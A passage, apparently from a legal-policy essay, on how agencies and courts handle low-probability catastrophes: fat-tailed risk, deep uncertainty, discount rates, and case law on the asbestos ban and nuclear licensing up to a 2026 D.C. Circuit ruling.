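Multiplying a single probability by a single loss is a simplification, because disasters come in many sizes and the expected loss depends on how quickly the larger ones become rare. On a bell curve, an outcome at least three standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above average has a chance of about 1 in 740, and one at least six above has a chance of about 1 in a billion. The probability falls much more slowly in a fat-tailed distribution. If doubling the distance from the average cut the probability by a factor of eight, the 1 in 740 would drop only to about 1 in 6,000. An analyst who assumes a bell curve when the tail is fat will leave out the outcomes that matter most.

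Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that a fat tail can make the value of protection infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. The theorem concerns how much a society should give up today to guarantee itself one extra unit of consumption in the future. That amount depends on how poor the society might be by then, because an extra unit is worth more to a poorer society.

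Weitzman assumed that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, as it does in the formula behind the household example. He also assumed that people don't know how widely future outcomes are spread and have to estimate the spread from limited data. This second assumption produces the fat tail. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, the data can't rule out a much wider curve than the best estimate, and averaging over all the possible widths gives extreme outcomes far more weight than any one bell curve would.

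A simplified version shows why the sum has no limit. Suppose consumption could halve once, twice, three times and so on, and each halving made an extra unit about 2.6 times as valuable. The analyst multiplies the value of an extra unit in each future by the probability of that future, then adds up the results. If each further halving were only a tenth as likely as the last, the terms would shrink and the total would be finite. With a fat tail, the probability might instead fall in proportion to 1/n⁴, where n is the number of halvings. Two halvings are then 16 times less likely than one, but five are only about 2.4 times less likely than four. Because the fifth halving makes an extra unit about 2.6 times as valuable, the fifth term is larger than the fourth, and each later term is larger than the one before it.

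Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up nearly everything for a little more security, which Weitzman did not recommend. Assuming a minimum level of consumption, however low, makes the total finite. But the result then depends heavily on the minimum the analyst chooses, and data cannot determine what it should be. Weitzman concluded that a cost-benefit analysis that ignores the tail may give a precise answer to the wrong problem.

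William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modeling of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under very limited conditions. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay any amount to avoid even the tiniest chance of extinction, which no society does. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again if the analyst limits how bad the worst outcome can be or uses a tail that thins out slightly faster. Nordhaus also pointed out that people can learn about a danger and change course before the worst arrives. That argument is stronger for slow changes such as warming than for sudden disasters.

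Nordhaus took tail risks seriously. Farber quotes him comparing carbon emissions to "planetary roulette" and recommending an insurance premium on top of the cost of known damage. He disagreed with Weitzman about whether the tail overwhelms the rest of the calculation. Nordhaus's position is the better one for regulatory purposes, because an infinite benefit would justify every version of a rule equally, including the most wasteful, and so could not help an agency choose between them. An agency can still apply Weitzman's warning by recalculating its benefits with thinner and fatter tails, and with different limits on the worst loss, and showing readers how much the answer changes. Under the 2003 text, agencies should already do this kind of testing when a result depends heavily on an assumption.

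### Deciding without agreed probabilities

Neither economist helps much when experts can't agree on any probabilities, a situation decision theorists call deep uncertainty. One traditional response is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Farber considers maximin too blunt and favors a variant that also looks at the best case. In his example, experts have two models of what a decision will lead to. One gives an expected harm of $1 billion and the other $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. The agency takes a weighted average:

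weighted harm = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

The weight α, between 0 and 1, expresses how pessimistic the official wants to be. At 0.5 the weighted harm is $5.5 billion, and at 0.8 it is $8.2 billion. Suppose a rule would cost $3 billion and prevent 60 percent of the harm under either model. Including the cost of the rule, society would lose $7 billion instead of $10 billion in the worst case, and $3.4 billion instead of $1 billion in the best. The rule reduces the weighted loss if α is above about 0.44.

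Farber likes this method because it takes only simple arithmetic and makes officials state their value judgments openly, including which cases are plausible enough to consider and how much weight the bad case deserves. He also describes a more elaborate technique from RAND, a research organization, in which analysts run a policy through hundreds or thousands of computer-generated futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and redesign it. The redesigned policy may not be the best in any one future, but it should do tolerably well in most.

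Farber suggested giving agencies a framework adapted from the language that the Council on Environmental Quality, another White House office, had written for environmental impact statements. Agencies and courts already knew that language, which had long covered low-probability catastrophes when credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. The suggestion has lost much of its appeal because the council withdrew its regulations in 2025.

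A harder problem for Farber is that with only two models, α has the same effect as the probability that the worse model is true. A company challenging the rule would ask why the agency chose 0.5 instead of 0.3, just as it would challenge a probability. The legal researcher Alexander Phillips-Robins rejects the idea of deep uncertainty. He wants agencies to put numbers on catastrophic risks and to make a qualitative case for the rule alongside them. The general argument for this position is that an agency can't avoid probabilities by declining to state them. If it drops the dam rule, it is acting as though the work would reduce the chance of collapse by less than 2 in 1,000, so it might as well state that estimate and let others check it.

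Farber's best evidence on the other side is a classic experiment with two urns. One holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and the other holds the two colors in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn whichever color they have to bet on, even though red and blue can't both make up less than half of the second. Economists often call this preference irrational, but Farber thinks it is often sensible outside the laboratory. When two models of a disaster give completely different answers, the experts probably don't understand the process, and both models may be wrong.

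He is right, but that is a reason to give a wide range of probabilities and explain it, which Phillips-Robins's approach allows. His approach also fits the 2003 text better, since OMB wants probabilities wherever an agency can defend them. If a court rejects the number, the agency can still rely on a qualitative case under *Chenery*, provided it made clear that the case was an independent reason for the rule. Farber's weighted average is more useful when the experts the agency consults refuse to give odds at all.

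Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, has tried to work out when an agency should simply avoid the worst case. According to Farber, Sunstein first proposed a series of precautionary principles for catastrophes. The mildest would only require regulators to take very unlikely disasters into account. A stronger one would add a margin of safety that depends on its cost, and the strongest would sometimes require regulators to try to eliminate the worst case.

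Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) argues that maximin is generally a terrible rule for regulators. For example, under Farber's two models, maximin would still favor the $3 billion rule if it cost $5.9 billion, because society would lose $9.9 billion in the worst case with the rule and $10 billion without it. To save $0.1 billion in the worst case, society would accept being $5.3 billion worse off if the milder model turned out to be right.

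Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, or whose distribution has a fat tail. In those cases, it can make sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case (the maximin rule), if doing so does not impose very high costs or give up very large gains. He warns that a new technology may also offer a small chance of an extraordinary benefit, which a regulator focused on the worst case would ignore. If the probability of the catastrophe is small but known, he sees no need for maximin, since expected value will justify precautions when the loss is large enough. Even under the exception, an agency must roughly compare costs and benefits, because it has to estimate what a precaution would cost and decide how much is too much.

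### The circular's weight in court

The White House addresses Circular A-4 to agencies, and it does not bind judges. OIRA enforces the circular when reviewing agencies' drafts, and Clark gave independent agencies until April 21, 2025, to start complying fully with that review. The circular has some basis in statute, because OMB's 2023 *Circular No. A-4* cites the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act as one source of its authority. But Executive Order 14192 repeats the 1993 order's disclaimer of enforceable rights, and a company can't defeat a rule just by showing that the agency departed from the guidance.

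A court can, however, use the departure as evidence of poor reasoning. If the agency quadrupled the dam rule's benefit to reflect public fear of disasters and didn't explain why, a challenger would point out that OMB asks for an explanation, and a judge applying *State Farm* would probably want one too. The same goes for an agency that reported only its worst scenario. In either case a good explanation could save the rule. For example, the agency might show that a collapse would ruin a few uninsured towns instead of spreading the loss across the country. Following the circular doesn't guarantee success either, since an analysis can meet all of OMB's requirements and still overlook an important part of the problem.

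The return to the 2003 text creates a risk for agencies that change position. An agency that proposed a rule in 2024 using risk-averse estimates, and now wants to abandon the rule, can explain its new method by pointing out that OMB has restored risk neutrality as the default. But this does not show that the danger is smaller. The 2003 text also lets an agency depart from the default for good reason, so a court could still ask why the agency's 2024 reasons no longer hold.

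## Discounting future catastrophes

The dam rule has been easy to judge in one respect, because its costs and benefits arrive together, year by year. Most precautions cost money at once and pay off much later, if they pay off at all. To compare the two, an agency converts future amounts into present value with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which it reduces them:

present value = future amount ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

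Suppose the dam's owner has to pay $500 million at the outset instead of $20 million a year, and the stronger dam lasts 50 years. The agency still estimates an expected benefit of $30 million a year. Those 50 years of benefits are worth $943 million today at a discount rate of 2 percent, $772 million at 3 percent and $414 million at 7 percent. With the same estimate of annual benefits, the rule passes comfortably at 2 or 3 percent and fails at 7.

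### Why a later dollar counts for less

The Council of Economic Advisers (2017), which advises the President, gave two reasons for discounting. People would rather consume now than later, and firms could earn a return on the resources a rule takes from them. If capital earns 7 percent, $34 million invested today grows to $1 billion in 50 years, so spending much more than $34 million today to prevent a $1 billion loss in 50 years seems wasteful.

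A third reason is that future people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. A formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey combines this with impatience:

discount rate = impatience + (weight × growth rate)

The weight expresses how quickly a dollar loses importance as people get richer. According to Cordes, the British government uses 1.5 percent for impatience, a weight of 1 and growth of 2 percent, which gives a discount rate of 3.5 percent.

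All three reasons are weaker for a catastrophe. Impatience describes how people treat their own future, and it seems a poor reason for one generation to discount the deaths of another. The investment argument holds only if the money survives the disaster and somebody passes it on to the victims. The growth argument depends on people becoming richer, but a severe enough disaster would make them poorer. If the economy shrank by 2 percent a year, the British figures would give a discount rate of minus 0.5 percent, and a future dollar would be worth more than a present one. An agency can address the growth problem by giving extra weight to losses in bad futures, as in the risk-aversion adjustment, and keeping an ordinary discount rate for the passage of time.

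### From 3 and 7 percent to 2 and back

OMB's first guidelines used a discount rate of 10 percent, which it cut to 7 percent in 1992. In its 2003 circular, OMB asked agencies for results at both 3 and 7 percent. The 3 percent rate came from the return on long-term government debt after inflation, a measure of how people trade present for future consumption. The 7 percent rate approximated the pre-tax return on private capital and was meant for rules whose costs displace investment. For rules with important effects on later generations, OMB allowed agencies to add a calculation at a lower but positive rate, and mentioned estimates between 1 and 3 percent. Agencies still had to report results at the two standard rates.

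Interest rates then fell. The Council of Economic Advisers concluded in 2017 that the lower rate should be 2 percent at most. In an appendix to the new circular, OMB (2023) took the average inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year Treasury securities from 1993 to 2022, which was 1.7 percent, and added 0.3 points to switch to a different measure of inflation, which gave 2 percent. OIRA noted in *Biden-Harris Administration Releases Final Guidance to Improve Regulatory Analysis* (2023) that one common measure of the government's real borrowing rate had been below 3 percent in every quarter since 2003. OIRA dropped the 7 percent rate because it thought agencies could account for lost investment and economy-wide risk better in other ways, such as converting lost investment into the consumption it would have paid for and discounting that.

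The 2 percent rate applied to effects up to 2079, then fell in steps to 1.1 percent for 2164 to 2172. OMB planned to update the rates every three years, but President Trump's 2025 order revoked the appendix along with the circular and restored the earlier rates of 3 and 7 percent. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, a group that monitors federal websites, records that EPA told its staff in September 2025 to enter the old rates by hand because COBRA, its tool for estimating the benefits of cleaner air, still defaulted to 2 percent.

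Here is what a loss of $1 trillion is worth today at each rate:

| Years until the loss | At 7% | At 3% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $508 billion | $744 billion | $820 billion |
| 50 | $34 billion | $228 billion | $372 billion |
| 150 | $39 million | $12 billion | $51 billion |

For a disaster ten years away, lowering the discount rate from 7 to 2 percent raises the value of prevention by about 60 percent. The two sides' engineers in the dam case differed by a factor of three over the probability, so an agency worried about a near disaster should expect more dispute over the probability than over the discount rate. The same change in rate multiplies the value of prevention by about eleven for a disaster 50 years away, and by more than a thousand for one 150 years away. At 150 years, hardly any plausible precaution passes a cost-benefit test at 7 percent.

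### Why uncertainty lowers the long-term rate

Nobody knows what interest rates will be in a century. Weitzman showed in the 1990s that an analyst should average the present values calculated at each possible rate, which gives a different result from discounting at the average rate.

Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to turn out to be 1 or 5 percent. A $1 trillion loss in 100 years is worth $370 billion today at 1 percent and under $8 billion at 5 percent, for an average of $189 billion. Discounting at the average rate of 3 percent would give only $52 billion. The single rate that gives $189 billion is about 1.7 percent. The equivalent rate is 2.8 percent over ten years and 1.4 percent over 200 years. It falls because the 5 percent case contributes almost nothing to the average once enough time has passed.

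OMB did the same thing on a larger scale. It simulated 100,000 paths for future interest rates, averaged the discount factors (the present value of one future dollar) across them, and calculated the yearly rates that would produce those averages. Under the resulting schedule, a $1 trillion loss 150 years from now has a present value of about $79 billion, compared with $51 billion at a constant 2 percent rate.

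Equitable Growth's *Circular A–4 Comment Letter* (2023) supported the falling schedule because of this uncertainty and the ethical questions raised when one generation decides for another. Cordes accepted that the literature gave some support to a falling schedule, but warned that the size and timing of the drop depend heavily on the assumed spread of future rates. He thought OMB had offered little justification for its particular schedule.

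Several objections concerned the 2 percent rate itself. Cordes argued that the Federal Reserve had deliberately held rates down for part of the period OMB averaged. He preferred 3 percent, with 2 percent as a low case and 4 or 5 percent as a high one. Viscusi, in *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, wanted agencies to keep reporting results at 3 percent too, partly for the same reason and partly so readers could compare new rules with old ones. *Advice on Guidance*, another peer review, pointed out that many people face rates of 3 percent or more. Broughel (2023) went furthest, calling the choice of rate an ethical one and OMB's method no better scientifically than drawing a number out of a hat.

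Broughel is right that a government cannot determine what it owes future generations from bond yields. But his objection applies equally to the 3 percent rate, which OMB derived in almost the same way from older data. Viscusi's suggestion seems the most useful for a contested rule, because a challenger gains little by attacking either rate if the rule passes at both 2 and 3 percent.

### Future people and people abroad

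A discount rate determines how much a future loss counts. An agency also has to decide whose losses to count, and people often confuse the two questions.

If a disaster kills everyone ten years from now and the agency counts only people alive at the time, the loss falls on a single date and the discount rate makes little difference, as in the first row of the table. The rate matters much more if the agency also counts the people who would otherwise have lived later. Suppose it values their lives at $1 trillion a year without end. (The figure is far too low, but its size does not affect the comparison.) The loss of those later lives is then worth about $7 trillion today at 7 percent, $25 trillion at 3 percent and $41 trillion at 2 percent. Lowering the rate from 7 to 2 percent increases this loss more than fivefold, even though the disaster is only ten years away. At a rate of zero the loss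 would be infinite, which raises again the problem Nordhaus found in the dismal theorem.

One argument for leaving these lives out is that the value of a statistical life measures what living people pay to protect themselves, and someone who never exists loses nothing. Livermore's point about extinction supports counting them. OMB did not settle the question in either version of the circular. In 2003 it said that future citizens cannot take part in decisions that affect them and that society should consider their interests. That principle clearly covers people who will live downstream of the dam in 2070, but it is much less clear whether it covers people who would exist only if the rule worked.

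Richard Revesz, who headed OIRA when it issued the 2023 text, had earlier distinguished two other cases in a law review article that the U.S. Senate reprinted in a hearing record. Someone who breathes a carcinogen today and falls ill in 30 years may reasonably care less about the later illness, so discounting it respects that person's preferences. Discounting harm to a later generation reduces the value of one person's life because of another person's impatience, and Revesz thought that needed a different justification.

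OMB's guidance is more explicit about people abroad. The 2003 text excludes foreign effects from the main total. In 2023, OMB still focused on US citizens and residents but listed reasons to consider effects abroad: other countries might respond to US action on a shared problem, harm abroad might affect American military or diplomatic interests, and a common method might help governments cooperate. An agency that included foreign effects in its main estimate also had to show the domestic effects separately where it reasonably could, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center explains.

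OIRA also argued that it was inconsistent to object to counting foreigners' benefits, since agencies had always counted a regulated company's full costs even though some of its shareholders live abroad. Cordes suggested asking instead how much Americans would pay to protect people in other countries. He thought research supported a positive amount, but less than a dollar for each dollar of foreign benefit, and he would have reported the result as a separate range.

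Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population. If a disaster killed people at the same rate everywhere, and an agency valued all lives equally, counting the whole world would multiply the lives lost by about 24. A rule costing $1 billion a year to prevent a $10 trillion domestic loss breaks even if it lowers the yearly risk by 1 in 10,000. If worldwide losses count, a reduction of about 1 in 240,000 is enough. When an agency can defend the domestic figure, it has good reason to base the rule on that figure and avoid the argument over whether to count losses abroad.

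### The asbestos ban

The fullest judicial treatment of discounting is the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), which struck down most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, a fireproof mineral used in brake linings, cement pipe and roofing. Asbestos fibers cause lung cancer and other fatal diseases, often decades after a person inhales them.

EPA began work on its asbestos ban in 1979 and issued it in 1989 under the Toxic Substances Control Act. *A Hard Look at A Soft Analysis* (Wecker, 1994) reports that the rule would have eliminated about 94 percent of asbestos products in three stages. EPA expected it to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Asbestos companies sued, saying the ban would destroy their industry.

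The statute required EPA to support its rule with "substantial evidence," which the court considered a stricter test than arbitrary-and-capricious review, and to choose the least burdensome rule that would protect people adequately. Judge Jerry Smith mainly objected that EPA had compared a near-total ban with no further regulation and had not calculated what anything in between would achieve. EPA had also refused to consider the cancer risk from the materials that would replace asbestos. Smith then set out his concerns about EPA's arithmetic to guide the agency when it reconsidered.

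EPA and OMB had disagreed about whether to discount lives since 1984. Many politicians and senior officials called the practice evil during that debate, according to *Discounting Human Life* in Resources. EPA's final analysis compared discounted costs with lives both discounted and undiscounted. Smith insisted on discounting both costs and lives, for "an apples-to-apples comparison."

Agencies that discount future costs have a good reason to discount future lives saved as well. Imagine a rule that costs $100 million and saves ten lives whenever the agency issues it. If the agency discounts only the costs, at 3 percent, waiting a year cuts the present value of the cost to about $97 million and still saves ten lives. The same comparison favors waiting every year after that, so the agency would never act.

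Smith also faulted EPA for discounting from the date of exposure even though the illness might appear much later. At a 3 percent discount rate, preventing a death 30 years after exposure counts as preventing about 0.4 of a death at the time of exposure, so EPA's method overstated the benefits. He accepted that exposure and harm coincide for an immediately fatal poison, and the same would be true of a sudden disaster such as a dam collapse.

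EPA had counted lives saved over only 13 years, to 2000, and called any later ones "unquantified benefits." A 20-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than 30 years after the calculation ended. Smith let the agency choose the period but held that 13 years was too short. The same mistake would make the $500 million dam rule fail a cost-benefit test, because its first 13 years of benefits are worth only $319 million at a 3 percent discount rate and most of its value comes later.

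EPA relied on unquantified benefits, the lives saved after 2000, to defend bans that looked very expensive. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives by 2000 for $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million each. Judge Smith wrote that unquantified benefits can "permissibly tip the balance in close cases," but that an agency may not use them to justify any cost, no matter how high. He reserved the category for benefits that an agency still cannot quantify after its best attempt.

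A break-even calculation would have shown how many unquantified lives the pipe ban had to save to be worthwhile. At $10 million a life and without discounting, the ban had to save between 13 and 23 people in total. EPA could then have asked whether the ban could plausibly save another 10 to 20 people after 2000, given how long asbestos pipe lasts and how slowly the diseases develop.

Smith's principle is stricter than anything in *Michigan*, where the Supreme Court let agencies weigh benefits they could not price. An agency that cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe is in a better position than EPA was, because EPA could have continued its calculation but chose to stop. Even so, Smith would let an unquantified benefit decide only a close case, and a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe may have almost no other benefits to make the case close.

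The Fifth Circuit deferred to EPA on the choice of discount rate. In a footnote, it accepted the agency's 3 percent because real interest rates had historically run between 2 and 4 percent. The D.C. Circuit was similarly deferential in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), where it let the department use OMB's 10 percent rate to value future damage to natural resources. The Fifth Circuit also upheld EPA's decision to ignore the ban's effects on foreign countries, since the statute referred to the "national economy." Excluding those effects helped EPA in this case, because Canadian producers had wanted their losses counted.

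Nakayama (1992) praised the decision in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* as an example of how courts can prevent wasteful regulation. Wecker thought it would hamper EPA's control of every toxic substance, not just asbestos. EPA's asbestos ban survived for five kinds of paper and felt products and for new uses of asbestos. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement from the statute in 2016 (Rothschild 2024). Judge Smith's criticisms of EPA's discounting and 13-year horizon did not depend on that requirement, so a company challenging another agency's analysis can still cite them.

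## Nuclear accidents: courts reviewing probability multiplied by consequence

EPA could estimate future asbestos deaths from past ones, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has far less experience of the disasters it has to judge. Opponents of its decisions have challenged its estimates in court since the 1970s, producing the longest line of rulings on low-probability disasters.

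Most of these suits rely on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Before an agency takes a major step such as licensing a reactor, NEPA requires it to publish an environmental impact statement, which describes the effects and the alternatives. The agency can skip the statement if a shorter study, called an environmental assessment, finds that the effects will not be significant. NEPA does not dictate the agency's decision, so an agency that has properly studied a danger may go ahead anyway. A successful challenge usually leads to a better study without making the plant safer.

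Industry challenged the mercury rule and the asbestos ban because it thought EPA had regulated too strictly. In the nuclear cases, states, tribes and environmental groups argue that the NRC has underestimated the danger, so judges who defer to the agency usually leave a low estimate in place. The NRC also only has to assess the danger in these cases, which it does by multiplying the probability of an accident by the harm it would do, and doesn't have to show that a precaution is worth its cost.

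### The zero-release assumption

In the 1970s the NRC wanted to avoid arguing about nuclear waste afresh in every licensing case. It drew up Table S-3, which listed the environmental effects of making and disposing of reactor fuel, and told its licensing boards to use the figures. The table assumed zero release from waste in permanent underground storage once the repository was sealed, although no such repository existed. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, objected that the zero hid how uncertain the NRC was, and the D.C. Circuit struck the table down.

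The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, Justice O'Connor (1983) noted that the NRC had acknowledged the uncertainty and concluded that it was too small to change the decision on any individual plant. The zero was also only one entry in a table that was cautious overall because it overstated other releases. For example, the NRC had assumed that all the gases in the fuel would escape before anyone sealed the repository.

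The NRC also had scientific reasons for the zero. A lawyer defending the table told the Supreme Court that ground water might enter the repository but would move very slowly. By the time it carried waste to the surface, the waste would be so decayed and diluted that the most exposed person would receive a dose roughly equal to natural background radiation.

O'Connor added that when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science," a court must generally be "at its most deferential." Agencies have quoted this remark ever since. Elliott (2021) objects that the Court did not need it to reach its result, and that no court has explained how "most deferential" differs from the considerable deference agencies already get on scientific facts. Three years earlier, in the benzene case, the Court had applied the ordinary standard to science that was just as unsettled. The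 criticism is fair, since O'Connor's other reasons would have been enough. The remark has also been a weak predictor of results, because a later court quoted it while ruling against the NRC.

### A terrorist attack with no known probability

In December 2001, the utility PG&E applied to store spent fuel in steel and concrete casks at Diablo Canyon, its nuclear plant on the California coast. Spent fuel no longer produces energy efficiently, but it stays radioactive for thousands of years. The Sierra Club and a local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, asked the NRC to study how a terrorist attack on the casks would affect the environment. The NRC refused, and the groups challenged the refusal in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

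The NRC argued first that an attack was too far removed from its decision to grant a license. It cited a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court held that NEPA did not cover the anxiety that restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island might cause. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Thomas (2006) replied that the earlier case concerned the psychological effects of a physical risk, whereas the groups were asking about the physical event itself. The NRC could therefore ignore an attack only if it was "remote and highly speculative." He found that description inconsistent with the NRC's "top to bottom" review of security against the same threat. The NRC had also required reactor operators since 1977 to plan for a hypothetical attack, down to the number of attackers and their weapons.

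The NRC's second argument, which matters most for tail risks, was that nobody could calculate the probability of an attack, so any study would be meaningless. Thomas answered that even without knowing the odds, an agency can examine how attackers might strike, where a plant is vulnerable and how much radiation would escape. The NRC had itself recommended this approach where data were scarce, in its 1983 proposal on severe accidents, and suggested relying on experts for either numerical estimates or judgments in words.

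The NRC also objected that NEPA does not require an agency to analyze the worst case. That had been true since 1986, but the groups were asking for the range of likely results of an attack, not the most extreme one. Finally, the NRC said it could not discuss security in public. Thomas thought secrecy might justify withholding parts of a study, but not refusing to do one or to hear from the public. The NRC then studied an attack on the casks and found no significant impact, a finding the Ninth Circuit upheld in 2011.

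The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey and Pennsylvania, has taken the opposite view. In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), its majority let the NRC leave out sabotage because the challengers had not shown how to analyze a risk that the agency could not quantify. Thomas quoted the dissent in that case to support his point that no law lets the NRC ignore an unquantifiable risk. In 2009 the Third Circuit rejected the Ninth Circuit's approach in a case about renewing the license of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey. It held that terrorists' choices, and the work of other agencies responsible for stopping them, broke the causal link between a license and an attack. It added that the NRC had in any case already compared sabotage with an ordinary severe accident and found the consequences no worse.

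The Ninth Circuit has the better argument about risks that can't be quantified. If an agency leaves out a risk because it can't measure the probability, its final estimate will be the same as if the probability were zero. The Third Circuit's argument about causation is stronger, but it applies only when somebody causes the disaster deliberately, so it wouldn't excuse an agency from studying an earthquake or a failed pump.

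### Probability and consequence

The government had planned to bury the country's spent fuel at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but the Department of Energy withdrew its application in 2010. Fuel kept accumulating at the plants, mostly in deep pools of water. That December the NRC nevertheless found that a repository would be available "when necessary," and that fuel could stay safely at a plant for 60 years after the plant's license expired, double its previous figure. The findings applied to all future licenses, so opponents could not contest them plant by plant. Four states, environmental groups and the Prairie Island Indian Community, which lives beside a reactor in Minnesota, asked the D.C. Circuit to strike them down.

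In *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), the challengers argued that the NRC had to prepare an environmental impact statement unless the danger was "remote and speculative." The NRC argued that showing a very low probability was enough to avoid one. Chief Judge Sentelle rejected both positions. He wrote that an agency must examine both the probability of a harm and its consequences, and may skip the consequences only if the harm is so remote and speculative that its probability is effectively zero. Otherwise it must weigh the two together, though it may still conclude that the expected harm is insignificant.

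The repository finding failed because the NRC had never considered what would happen if the country did not build one. A "reasonable assurance" of success still left a real chance of failure, particularly when nobody had proposed a new site. The NRC pointed to Table S-3, which the Supreme Court had upheld in *Baltimore Gas*, but the table assumed that a repository would exist and so did not cover what would happen without one.

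The NRC relied on the fact that past leaks from the pools had done little harm. Sentelle replied that those leaks might have been harmless because of where they happened, or through "sheer luck," and that they revealed little about another 30 years of storage. The NRC also cited its inspection program and 26 recommended safety improvements, but the improvements were untested, and having inspectors did not show that the pools wouldn't leak.

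The most serious danger was fire, because spent fuel can ignite if a pool loses its water. The NRC had studied the probability of a fire in detail and found it extremely low, but it had not examined the consequences at all. *Thousands of Half-Lives To Go* (Matos 2014) cites an estimate that a severe fire could cause as many as 28,000 fatal cancers and $59 billion in damage. An agency can't judge the size of such a risk from its probability alone. Suppose the yearly chance of a fire that severe were one in a million at each of 50 sites. Over 60 years, the chance of any such fire would be only 0.3 percent, but the expected toll would be 84 deaths. If each fire would kill only 28 people, the expected toll would be less than a tenth of one death.

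Harnett (2013) welcomed the decision in *New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* as a departure from earlier rulings that had accepted equally thin work from the NRC. The decision was narrow. Sentelle said he shared the challengers' doubts that anyone would ever build a repository, but he did not rule on how likely it was that one would be built. He also said a court would owe the NRC considerable deference once the agency had weighed probability against consequence.

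### The redone analysis

The NRC responded with a full impact statement that considered storing fuel at the plants indefinitely. The states and environmental groups sued again, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the new analysis in *New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), in an opinion by the same judge.

The NRDC complained that the NRC still gave no figure for the chance that the country would never build a repository. The court accepted a discussion in words because the NRC's regulations require numbers only as far as practicable, and the NRDC had not suggested any other way to assess the chance. An agency can therefore meet the 2012 test without a numerical probability, as long as it discusses how likely the event is and studies the consequences.

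The states complained that the NRC had not used worst-case figures. The agency had based its fire estimates on two locations, with surrounding populations of 300 and 860 people per square mile. Its earthquake data covered about 70 percent of reactor sites, and it admitted that an accident could do more harm in more crowded places. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit had said that a single analysis for all plants was particularly suitable if the NRC used cautious upper-bound assumptions. The court now explained that such assumptions were helpful but not essential. The analysis had to be thorough but did not have to be perfect, and people near an unusual plant could ask the NRC to waive the general findings for that plant.

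The court's treatment of the distant future is the least convincing part of the ruling. The NRC assumed that somebody would look after the fuel forever and replace the dry casks every 100 years. It admitted that the effects would be "catastrophic" if nobody did, but called that possibility "remote" because the government was unlikely to abandon such visible sites. The D.C. Circuit accepted the assumption, partly because it made the other effects easier to assess. Matos had objected to an earlier draft of the analysis on the grounds that the industry had only about 70 years' experience storing spent fuel.

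Her objection is stronger than the court allowed, because an event that is remote in any one year can become likely over the time the fuel stays dangerous. If the chance of abandonment were 1 in 10,000 each year, it would reach about 10 percent over 1,000 years and 63 percent over 10,000.

### A margin of 120

The D.C. Circuit's most recent ruling concerns the reactors themselves. A reactor's original license lasts up to forty years, and by the end of 2024 the NRC had renewed the licenses of 85 of the 94 reactors operating in the United States. That year the agency revised the general impact statement it uses for renewals and classed the environmental impact of severe accidents, which substantially damage a reactor's core, as "small."

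The NRC meant that the "probability-weighted consequences" of such an accident were low, not that the accident would do little harm. This is the expected-value calculation from the dam example, with environmental harm in place of dollars. Two environmental groups, Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club, argued that the NRC had neglected how aging parts and climate change make accidents more likely. The court accepted that the groups' members living near reactors could sue over such a small risk, but it rejected the challenge on July 21, 2026.

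Judge Garcia's opinion in *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026) depends heavily on the NRC's margin for error. In 1996 the NRC had set a deliberately high upper bound for the expected harm and judged even that to be small. The 2024 estimates, which included earthquakes and other hazards that the NRC had not quantified in 1996, were on average about 120 times lower. The NRC called this a "decrease of more than 10,000 percent," but the actual drop was about 99 percent. The NRC expected some other factors to raise the risk four or five times. Even if the new estimates were increased fivefold to account for those factors, they would still be about 24 times below the 1996 bound.

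The groups did not dispute that the estimate would have to rise more than a hundredfold before it threatened the NRC's conclusion. They argued that parts fail more often as they age, whereas the NRC had assumed a constant failure rate. The NRC replied that it renews a license only if the operator can manage aging, and that it monitors pumps and other active equipment throughout a plant's life. In 2014 its staff had identified gaps in their knowledge of aging, but the agency had followed up with years of research and new guidance.

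The groups said the court had rejected this argument in 2012, when the NRC had relied on its inspectors to rule out leaks. Garcia distinguished the earlier case because the NRC had then used its safety programs instead of an analysis. This time it had estimated the harm from accidents, in an appendix of more than 100 pages, and used the programs to justify one assumption in that estimate.

The climate objection failed for similar reasons. The NRC had found that earthquakes and fires usually contribute much more to the danger than winds and floods. It had declined to model how climate change would affect storms, partly because its margin was large enough to cover the resulting error. Garcia observed that nobody had offered any estimate, "or even speculation," suggesting that worse storms could use up much of that margin.

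This is a sensible way to handle an input that nobody can measure well, and it resembles break-even analysis. The NRC needed to know only that climate change was very unlikely to increase the danger a hundredfold, not how large the increase would be. But the margin is an average across many plants, and a plant on a flood-prone river might have a much smaller one. Garcia noted that opponents can still ask the NRC to waive the general finding for such a plant, and that operators must report significant new information when they apply for renewal.

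Few agencies have so much room for error. An error of one-third in the dam rule's expected benefit could erase its advantage, so a judge could not dismiss an overlooked factor there as too small to matter.

### What Seven County adds

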